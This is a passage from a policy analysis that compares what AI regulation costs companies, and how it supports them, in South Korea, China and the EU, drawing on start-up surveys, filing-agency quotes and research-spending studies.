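When asked which provision would restrict them most, 28% of the companies named the certification scheme, although certification under the Act is voluntary. Another 24% named transparency about datasets, 18% the duties around high-risk AI and 16% labelling. Their most common complaint was that the standards were unclear. The survey is therefore good evidence that companies were confused, but weak evidence of what compliance costs. Confusion also has costs. The Asia Business Daily's *Does This Qualify as High-Impact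 AI?* reported that companies without in-house lawyers were busy visiting law firms in January.

No comparable survey seems to have followed after January 2026, so how much readiness improved is unknown. In September, Startup Alliance was still asking the National Assembly to reform the AI Basic Act, according to Money Today (2026). It also asked for reforms covering medical services, digital finance and the Capital Markets Act, so AI rules were only one of the start-ups' concerns.

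Another Startup Alliance survey, of 101 AI start-ups, comes closer to comparing promotion with regulation. The Asia Business Daily's *Startup Alliance Publishes Report on "AI Policy Directions Expected by Startups"* reports that in October 2025 the companies had the highest hopes for better AI infrastructure, followed by regulatory reform, finance and open data. This suggests that a start-up may value computing power more than lighter rules. But the survey measured only hopes, and most companies would accept cheaper computing power even if it did not improve their products.

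### The cost of filing in China

In China, waiting for approval can cost a start-up much more than preparing the application. For ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*, the writer posed as a student start-up and contacted agencies that advertise on Taobao, an online marketplace. The agencies quoted between 15,000 and 80,000 yuan (about $2,000–11,000) for help with a generative AI filing. ChinaTalk says the review usually takes two to five months. A company that fails and has to start again might wait up to a year.

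The highest quote is close to the Commission's €10,000, but it covers only the paperwork, and the company still has to test and adjust its model. Suppose a start-up spends 200,000 yuan a month on wages and computing and can't earn anything until it launches. A four-month review would cost it 800,000 yuan, ten times the highest quote.

The quotes show what agencies charge for help, but agencies have a reason to make the process sound difficult. The quotes also don't give an average waiting time for all applicants.

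Counts of Chinese filings can also make the process look easier than it is. Gradient Flow's *Inside China's AI Registry* describes a public list of 3,739 AI tools from about 2,353 companies in April 2025. But Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* shows that only 302 generative AI services had completed the CAC's national filing by the end of 2024. The longer list probably consists mostly of algorithm filings. According to ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, which describes the system in 2024, algorithm filings were largely a formality, while the filing for generative AI involved several rounds of testing by the authorities.

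Large companies have an advantage because a five-person team must meet the same requirements as Alibaba with far less revenue to cover the cost. The Zhejiang scholars' draft tries to reduce this burden. Many companies already avoid much of it by building on a model that another company has filed. Between the end of 2024 and October 2026, local registrations of such apps rose about ninefold, while national filings rose about fourfold. The companies at the greatest disadvantage are therefore small teams that train their own models. Owners of filed models may benefit, because the rules give app developers another reason to become their customers.

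### Chinese support without a national AI law

China supports AI companies through plans and budgets, which don't require an AI law. The largest programme is AI Plus. On 16 October 2026 the State Council called for more high-quality data, coordinated growth in computing power and electricity supply, and more pilot testing, according to Xinhua's *Chinese premier chairs State Council executive meeting* (2026). NDRC officials said in November that AI Plus would continue through 2030, according to China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026).

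AI Plus can help a company find customers as well as resources. If a factory lets a start-up test software on its production line, the start-up gets realistic data and perhaps a first buyer. State-backed investment funds can provide capital in return for shares. A young company with no profits to tax may need this capital more than a tax break.

Many cities and districts have linked their support for AI companies to filing. ChinaTalk describes one-off rewards, refunds of research costs, computing subsidies and vouchers for using AI models. Some are worth hundreds of thousands or millions of yuan, so a successful applicant could receive several times what it spent on filing. But filing usually only makes a company eligible. Cities may also require it to be based locally, have a model above a certain size or compete with other applicants. Size requirements favour established developers, and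 the small teams that most need the money can't count on getting it.

The programmes' terms show what companies can apply for, but not how much they receive or whether they would have done the same work without help. A national AI law could make support more predictable by setting common conditions.

### What strong models can and can't prove

China's strong open-weight models do not show that its regulation helps AI companies. The rules for public AI services affect those services much more than they affect how a company trains a model or whether it lets people abroad download the weights. Skilled engineers, state support and a large home market could all explain the models' quality. American chip controls make training harder but also give developers a reason to do more with less computing power. Regulation may even have slowed these companies down, and model rankings would not include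 a start-up that ran out of money while waiting for approval.

The rules could have helped companies that build on other developers' models. ChinaTalk points out that these companies have less compliance work when a published model has already passed review. But they benefit only if the developer publishes the weights, which the filing rules don't require.

A better test would compare investment in public chatbots with investment in similar business tools that didn't have to file, before and after the measures took effect in August 2023. If investment in the chatbots fell behind only after that date, the measures would be a more likely cause.

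Europe's smaller share of frontier models is equally weak evidence that the AI Act hurts AI companies. The EU was behind the US in research spending long before the Act. The gap grew from 0.82% of GDP in 2005 to 1.40% in 2023, a year before the Act passed, according to *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026). The Act also covers American developers that sell in Europe, though it may burden European start-ups more if they depend on their home market and have fewer customers over whom to spread compliance costs.

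Tomić and Dragičević used data from 33 countries to estimate what explains the difference in research spending:

| Factor | Share of the EU–US difference |
|---|---|
| Fragmented capital markets | 51% |
| Mix of industries | 48% |
| Public research spending | 34% |
| Venture capital | 12% |
| Market size and integration | 8% |
| Strictness of regulation | 1.7%, not statistically significant |

The shares total more than 100% because the factors overlap. The results support the view that capital and public money matter more than regulation in general. They don't measure the AI Act's effect, because the regulation index covers product markets as a whole and the data end in 2023. They also don't isolate the effect of advanced chip supply, which matters far more for frontier models than for most research.

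The study's direct test of the AI Act is much weaker. The researchers compared 2021 with the previous five years and found that AI patent applications grew by 98% in the EU and 79% in the US. But the Commission only proposed the Act in 2021, and it became law three years later. The researchers also conclude that regulation fostered innovation when governments combined it with industrial policy, which would support a law that both promotes and regulates AI. However, they studied only three packages of EU rules, and two of those arrived together with large public programmes whose funding could have produced the growth without the rules.

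Data problems also make the Act's effect harder to isolate. In *Europe's AI challenge is not regulation*, Hajikhani reports that researchers in a study for the Commission found that Europe's main bottleneck was access to usable data, combined with fragmented compliance systems. Fragmented compliance is partly a regulatory problem, so the EU's rules may still be part of the problem. The finding suggests that simplifying how several laws work together could help more than weakening the AI Act alone.

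None of this proves the Act is harmless. An investor who disliked the 2021 proposal could have invested in an American company instead, and that decision would not appear in the patent counts or the release dates.

### Do clear rules increase trust and adoption?

Supporters of the Act argue that it can help companies sell AI. A hospital can't easily judge a diagnostic tool, so it may be more willing to buy one if the law requires the developer to test it. The position paper *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation* (2025) argues more broadly that duties matched to risk can turn a burden into a competitive advantage. Niestadt cites similar work by Karin Väyrynen and colleagues, who expect the Act to increase public trust and give companies the legal clarity to innovate with more confidence.

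These arguments are predictions. The Act's high-risk duties, such as conformity assessments, are not yet compulsory, so they have not had a chance to give hospitals and other buyers more confidence in AI. A rise in AI use after December 2027 would not prove that the duties caused it, since AI may also become cheaper and better. Researchers would need to compare high-risk uses with similar uses outside the category and check whether buyers knew about the rules.

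There is more evidence that companies want clarity. In the AI Pact survey, 75% of respondents named ambiguous requirements and a lack of guidance as a challenge. In the Commission's panel of small and medium-sized companies, 30% reported uncertainty about the Act's scope and rules, while 8% named bureaucracy or duplicate procedures. Korean start-ups had similar complaints. None of these surveys used a random sample, but the finding is more credible because companies in different places agree. This supports publishing standards and examples early, which would help companies under a strict or a lenient law.

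China's rules set exact pass rates, but a company that meets them may still wait months to launch, which can be expensive. The rules have also created business for firms that sell testing and compliance services. One of them, BotSmart, claims that China's AI safety market exceeded 89 billion yuan in 2024, a figure that ChinaTalk considers inflated. Even if the figure were accurate, much of that revenue would be a cost to the companies that have to buy the services.
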